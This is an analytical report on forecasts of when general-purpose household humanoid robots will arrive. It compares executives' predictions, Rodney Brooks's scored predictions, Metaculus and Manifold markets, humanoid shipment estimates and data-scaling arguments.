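Most dated forecasts come from people who run robot companies. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of ACE Robotics, and Gao Yang, co-founder and chief scientist of Spirit AI, both spoke to Reuters in Beijing (Gulf Times, 2026, *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'*; BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year*). AgiBot's Yao Maoqing gave his forecast at a conference in Macau (Ang, 2026, *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years*). Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every January, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

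Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the table converts it to calendar dates.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Predicted date | Interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2026 | Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | "ChatGPT moment" for robot AI | end of 2027 | wants to list the company's shares | Gulf Times |
| Aug 2026 | Wang Xiaogang | broad commercial use | 2031 to 2032 | same | Gulf Times |
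| Aug 2026 | Wang Xingxing, Unitree | breakthrough in robot AI | 2028 to 2029 at the earliest | sells robots | Gulf Times |
| Oct 2026 | Wang Xingxing | breakthrough in robot AI | late 2027 to late 2028 | same | TechRadar |
| Aug 2026 | Abhinav Gupta, Skild | robots appearing in more and more places | by late 2027 or early 2028 | sells a robot model | The Next Web |
| Sept 2026 | Gao Yang, Spirit AI | robots attempt tasks on spoken request | mid-2027 | company has raised over $670 million | BNN Bloomberg |
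| Sept 2026 | Gao Yang | simple jobs in commercial services | late 2028 | same | BNN Bloomberg |
| Sept 2026 | Yao Maoqing, AgiBot | 80% to 90% success on everyday tasks | 2029 to 2031 | sells robots and data; may list its shares | Ang |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 at the earliest | runs a warehouse-robot company | Brooks |
| 2025 | Rodney Brooks | robot hands in real use still "pathetic" beside human ones | beyond 2036 | same | Brooks |

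Gao's forecast is the earliest, but it is for one of the easiest events. He told Reuters that in mid-2027 a robot will respond to speech with reasonable actions "to attempt the task". The article opens with the much stronger claim that robots will complete most general-purpose tasks. Spirit AI's robots now succeed 90% of the time at simple tasks in structured living rooms, and Gao thinks entering homes will be far harder than working in factories or shops. Yao's "GPT-3.5" moment requires robots to succeed at common tasks 80% to 90% of the time. Gao and Yao may therefore disagree much less about robots than their dates suggest.

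Gupta uses "GPT moment" differently, to mean the spread of robots through factories, then airports and shopping centres, and finally homes. The Next Web reports that he expects all this within a year and a half, but in the same interview he calls deployment "a very slow process" and says robots aren't ready for homes. His timing makes sense only as a forecast of when the spread will begin.

Predicting an early date helps a company that is raising money or preparing to sell shares. But companies can also benefit from predictions of later dates, as with AgiBot's data business and Brooks's warehouse-robot company.

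Such forecasts can change quickly. The release of GPT-6 Astra led Wang Xingxing to bring his earliest date forward by almost a year between his first forecast and his second.

In CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, Ken Goldberg argues against expecting humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers "within a few short years", citing the data gap and the difficulty of picking up a glass. He gives no date of his own, and his argument does not rule out the 2030s.

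### Forecasts about AI in general

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put a 35% to 65% chance on "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" arriving before 2028. They define this as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so the forecast doesn't cover physical tasks. People could easily mistake it for a robot forecast because the report also describes the AI at one point as better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which might seem to include surgery and cooking.

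Forecasts of AI progress matter to anyone who expects general AI to solve robotics. Lifland and colleagues think an AI system that can replace a company's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so robot forecasts based on the 2027 prediction are also very uncertain.

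### How the wording moves the date

The table below shows forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Most of the table comes from *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) and another Metaculus page (2024), and the last row comes from *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023). Forecasters collectively put a 50% chance on the event happening by the median date. The range runs from the date by which they give it a 25% chance to the date by which they give it a 75% chance.

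| Event | Forecast as of | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's humanoids available to US consumers | Oct 2025 | May 2029 | July 2027 to June 2033 |
| A reliable, general household robot | Nov 2025 | April 2032 | March 2029 to Dec 2037 |
| A general-purpose robotic manipulator for under $1,000 | Nov 2025 | July 2032 | not listed |
| A robot on sale that can safely change a nappy unassisted | Nov 2025 | July 2041 | Nov 2033 to Sept 2061 |
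| A humanoid the public can't tell from a person | Dec 2024 | Feb 2050 | 2037 to 2073 |

The first and fourth rows both concern robots that families could buy, yet their medians are twelve years apart. A company can sell a robot that does very little, but a robot that changes nappies needs soft hands, near-perfect safety and the ability to cope with a wriggling baby.

In the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, traders on Manifold, a betting site where people mostly use play money, are betting on whether such a robot will exist before 2030. The rules are unusually detailed. The robot must work in a variety of homes, including homes with more than one level, and handle at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care. It must do them at least as well as most people and "within 500% of the average time it takes humans".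 It "can fail no more than 5% of the time on average", and any error that a person has to fix counts as a failure. Independent reviews or case studies must document all this in real homes.

Figure's Helix 2.5, with its 44% failure rate, is far from meeting these rules. Its laundry test covered only folding towels, whereas Manifold's definition of laundry includes washing, drying, ironing and putting clothes away. But the rules set no maximum price, so one very expensive prototype might be enough. Traders disagree about whether it would also need customers.

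A robot that just met the 5% limit and did five chores a day in a home would still need someone to step in about once every four days, so it wouldn't quite be working unattended. But the limit is much stricter than Wang Xingxing's test for a ChatGPT moment, which allows a robot to fail at 20% of tasks. On the curve from Xiaomi's scaling experiment, cutting failures from 20% to 5% takes about 100 times as much data. If developers' data double every year, the stricter limit adds between six and seven years. If they double every six months, it adds a little over three. Better training methods could shorten both delays, but two people who agree completely about the technology could still give dates several years apart because they use different limits.

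Forecasts vary with who makes them as well as with how the question is worded. Metaculus's figures for a reliable household robot imply roughly a 30% chance before 2030. On a Manifold market with almost the same title, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, traders gave 49% in December 2025, down from 67% at the start of that year.

Forecasters on Metaculus have become more confident about a looser target, a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. The chance they give of one being on sale before 2030 rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The page lists "resolution criteria uncertainties" among the factors that make a yes more likely, so some forecasters apparently expect a generous reading of the rules. In August 2026,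 Skild announced a model that can follow a video, and many humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so most of the remaining doubt is about what counts as general-purpose.

A single hard chore can also be a stricter test than a list of chores. In October 2024, forecasters gave only a 27% chance that an AI could work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030, as defined in Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. The robot in Manifold's question has to do only five of the six kinds of chore, so it could qualify without cooking.

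### How earlier forecasts turned out

Brooks has the longest public record of predictions about robots. In 2018 he predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, or one that could physically help elderly people in several ways, such as getting them out of bed and washing them. By mid-2026 he had seen no convincing demonstration of either, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he marked both predictions correct 18 months early. That seems fair, since neither robot is likely to appear by the end of 2027.

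But most of Brooks's robot predictions give only the earliest year in which something could happen. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a very cautious forecaster would score well. Brooks says that, if anything, he was slightly too optimistic overall. He also sometimes scores himself generously. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success, although they are a form of deep learning.

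Another of Brooks's predictions is now harder to score. He thought 2026 was the earliest a laboratory might demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home. In mid-2026 he wrote that nobody had done so, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide walkways. That September, Figure tested its robots in 30 real rented homes. But Brooks's definition includes steps and narrow paths between furniture, and Figure published results for chores but not for climbing steps.

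Sceptics have sometimes expected progress to be slower than it was, as Benjie Holson did with several of his household tasks. Optimists have also been wrong. In late 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview model was new, one Manifold trader thought a robot that met the market's rules would probably exist in 2025, but the market was still open at the end of that year.

There is more evidence about forecasts of AI in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Professional-level forecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

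If Todd's rule also holds for robot companies, Wang Xiaogang's forecast of the end of 2027 becomes some time between then and August 2030, and Gao's forecast of mid-2027 becomes the end of 2028 at the latest. But the rule comes from software, where no one has to wait for machines to be built or repaired, so robot companies' forecasts may well need a larger correction.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. METR then estimated a larger speedup from AI than they had expected. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

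Forecasts of robot shipments have recently been too low, though higher sales don't show that the robots are more capable than expected. In early June 2026, Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 humanoid sales in China that year (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month, the bank had raised its forecast to 50,000 (Chen, 2026, *China’s robot rush*).

### How many humanoids companies make

Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research (2026) reports over 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) attributes the figure mentioned earlier, more than 40,000 from China alone, to a Chinese industry committee.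 The committee may be using a broader definition of a humanoid. One count puts AgiBot's shipments at 8,400, and another puts them at 9,700.

| Source | First half of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | about 19,100 | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | none given |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | none given | over 510,000 |
| Chinese industry committee | over 40,000, China only | none given | none given |

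IDC's forecast for 2030 appears in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (IDC, 2026). Fortune reports that Omdia, another research firm, expects annual shipments to pass a million by the early 2030s.

Few of these robots do the kind of work that a general-purpose robot would take over. According to TechNode, more than 70% of shipments are for industrial and commercial use, but Counterpoint puts only 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics. Many of the commercial robots presumably greet visitors or perform.

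Humanoid shipments would have to grow by 70% a year to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030. Brooks's example of exceptionally fast growth in a complex technology is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, humanoid shipments would reach about 220,000 in 2030. A figure of 500,000 is still plausible, because it is easier to mass-produce humanoids than to add rocket launches, and first-half humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year.

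Growth of 70% a year would put about 1.1 million humanoids into the world between 2026 and 2030. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected about three times as many, with sales of 3.47 million before 2031 for domestic tasks alone. Brooks reports a still higher figure from the head of one humanoid company, who claimed that 10% of US households will have a robot by 2030. The US has roughly 130 million households, so this would require about 13 million robots. At 70% annual growth, manufacturers would not reach that total until 2035, even if every robot went to an American home.

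Price may be less of an obstacle than production. Before repairs and electricity, a $20,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $18 per hour of work if it works one hour a day, and less than $1 if it works 20 hours a day. One Manifold trader cites this kind of difference to argue that companies will rent robots to businesses first and that homes may have to wait decades. The trader is probably right that businesses will come first but too pessimistic about how long homes will wait, since families already buy dishwashers and cars that sit idle for most of the day.

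### Why software spreads faster than machines

Once a company has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing, but each additional robot needs its own motors, battery and hands, and somebody has to deliver it, set it up and repair it.

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people wrongly expect deployment to move as fast as research. He estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, because businesses have to change how they work, and that hardware takes longer. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for only about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. ChatGPT's rapid adoption is good evidence against his estimate for software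 that people can use without changing anything else, but weaker evidence for robots, which need space, supervision and new machinery.

A capable model could still spread quickly among existing robots. Humanoid shipments in 2025 and 2026 should total 63,000 to 73,000, and a company could send all of those robots a new model in days. Their owners would see a dramatic change, but most people would hardly notice because there are so few robots.

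The more than four million industrial arms in factories are a much larger target. In March 2026, Skild announced partnerships with the arm makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots to put its model into their machines, according to The Next Web. Most existing arms would need cameras, different grippers and a new safety assessment before they could do varied work, but that is quicker than building a robot. A model that works on ordinary arms could therefore change factories years before it changes homes.

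A larger fleet would also collect more data, which is the flywheel Goldberg hopes for. If 500,000 robots each worked eight hours a day, they would collect the 877 million hours in his data gap in about seven months, while 70,000 robots would need more than four years. But customers have to buy the robots first, so this data would mostly speed up progress after robots have become useful.

### What each of the four views implies

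The table gives rough dates under each of the four views. Dates without a forecaster's name are calculations from the figures in this and earlier sections, not predictions by the views' supporters.

| View | Broad ability | Unattended work in homes | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual deployment | no single date | early 2040s | how long each new market takes |
| Enough physical data | 2029 to 2031 | 2033 to 2039 | how fast the data grow |
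| Hands, touch and safety | after 2036 for skilled handwork (Brooks) | late 2030s or later | when good hands reach the market |
| General AI | late 2027 to late 2028 (Wang Xingxing) | around 2030 | whether AI can automate research, and how long physical tests take |

Ambi has the only long record of gradual deployment to extrapolate from. Its machines have spread from job to job within logistics for eight years. If robots took another eight years to spread through shops, hotels and similar workplaces, and eight more to become reliable in homes, they would be working unattended in homes in about 2042. One company's record is a weak basis for a date, and several companies working at once could be much faster.

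The data view gives more precise dates, though not necessarily more accurate ones. Xiaomi had about 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings in July 2026. Its scaling curve, which is based on only four tasks, implies that 95% success would take about 4 million hours and 99% about 800 million. If the stock of recordings doubled every six months, it would reach those totals in early 2029 and early 2033. If it doubled every year, it would reach them in late 2031 and mid-2039.

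If hands, rather than data, are the main limit, more data would speed the arrival of a robot that can tidy toys but not one that can fasten buttons. Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. Touch sensors could improve sooner than he thinks, given researchers' progress in 2026, but a company would still need time to make a hand that lasts for years.

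The general AI view implies the earliest dates and the widest spread. If automated AI researchers arrive during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and developers then need two or three years to build robots and test them in real homes, unattended robots would arrive around 2030. If AI systems turn out to be poor at inventing new methods, this view implies no particular date.

None of these dates is a forecast of when robots will become common. Under the market forecasts above, about 1.1 million humanoids will have shipped by the end of 2030, so even if Wang Xingxing is right about 2027 or 2028, most homes won't have one for years after that. To change this, production would have to grow much faster than 70% a year, perhaps by converting car factories to make robots, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

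### Which observations should move a forecast

An observation is useful to a forecaster if it is much more likely when robots will arrive soon than when they won't. Suppose you give a 30% chance to a reliable household robot before 2030. Then an independent test finds that a robot succeeds at 90% of chores it never trained on, in homes it has never seen. If you think that result is three times as likely if the household robot will arrive before 2030 as if it won't, your estimate should rise to 56%. A polished company video might be only 1.1 times as likely, so it should raise your estimate only to 32%.

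Tests with both new homes and new chores would be the most informative, since Epoch AI considers transfer the main bottleneck and Figure's test changed only the homes. For unattended work, the most useful number would be how often people have to help a working fleet, published over months and including the bad days. AgiBot's robots completed over 64,000 manufacturing tasks in a six-day livestream with a 99.99% success rate, but Yao said that preparing for it took a month of eight-hour overnight sessions. The result is impressive for a factory, but if every new job takes a month of preparation, it is weak evidence that a robot could do whatever its owner asks.

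People who think hands are the bottleneck should watch most closely how long new hands last in paid work and whether customers buy replacements. Those who expect more data to be enough should look for new points on the scaling curves, particularly success rates in unfamiliar places with ten times today's data. If success rates stopped improving there, the dates in the data row would be far too early.

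Shipments mainly show how quickly robots could become common. To meet TechNode's forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026, manufacturers would have to ship more than twice as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first. Doing so would be a reason to expect faster production growth. It would also suggest that the robots are becoming useful, but only if a rising share went to factories and warehouses and those customers placed repeat orders.

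Wang Xingxing's forecast should be the easiest to check because he named a model and a year. If OpenAI releases GPT-7 in 2027, anyone with a suitable robot arm can test within days whether the model can do the precise work that GPT-6 Astra failed at, such as inserting a plug.
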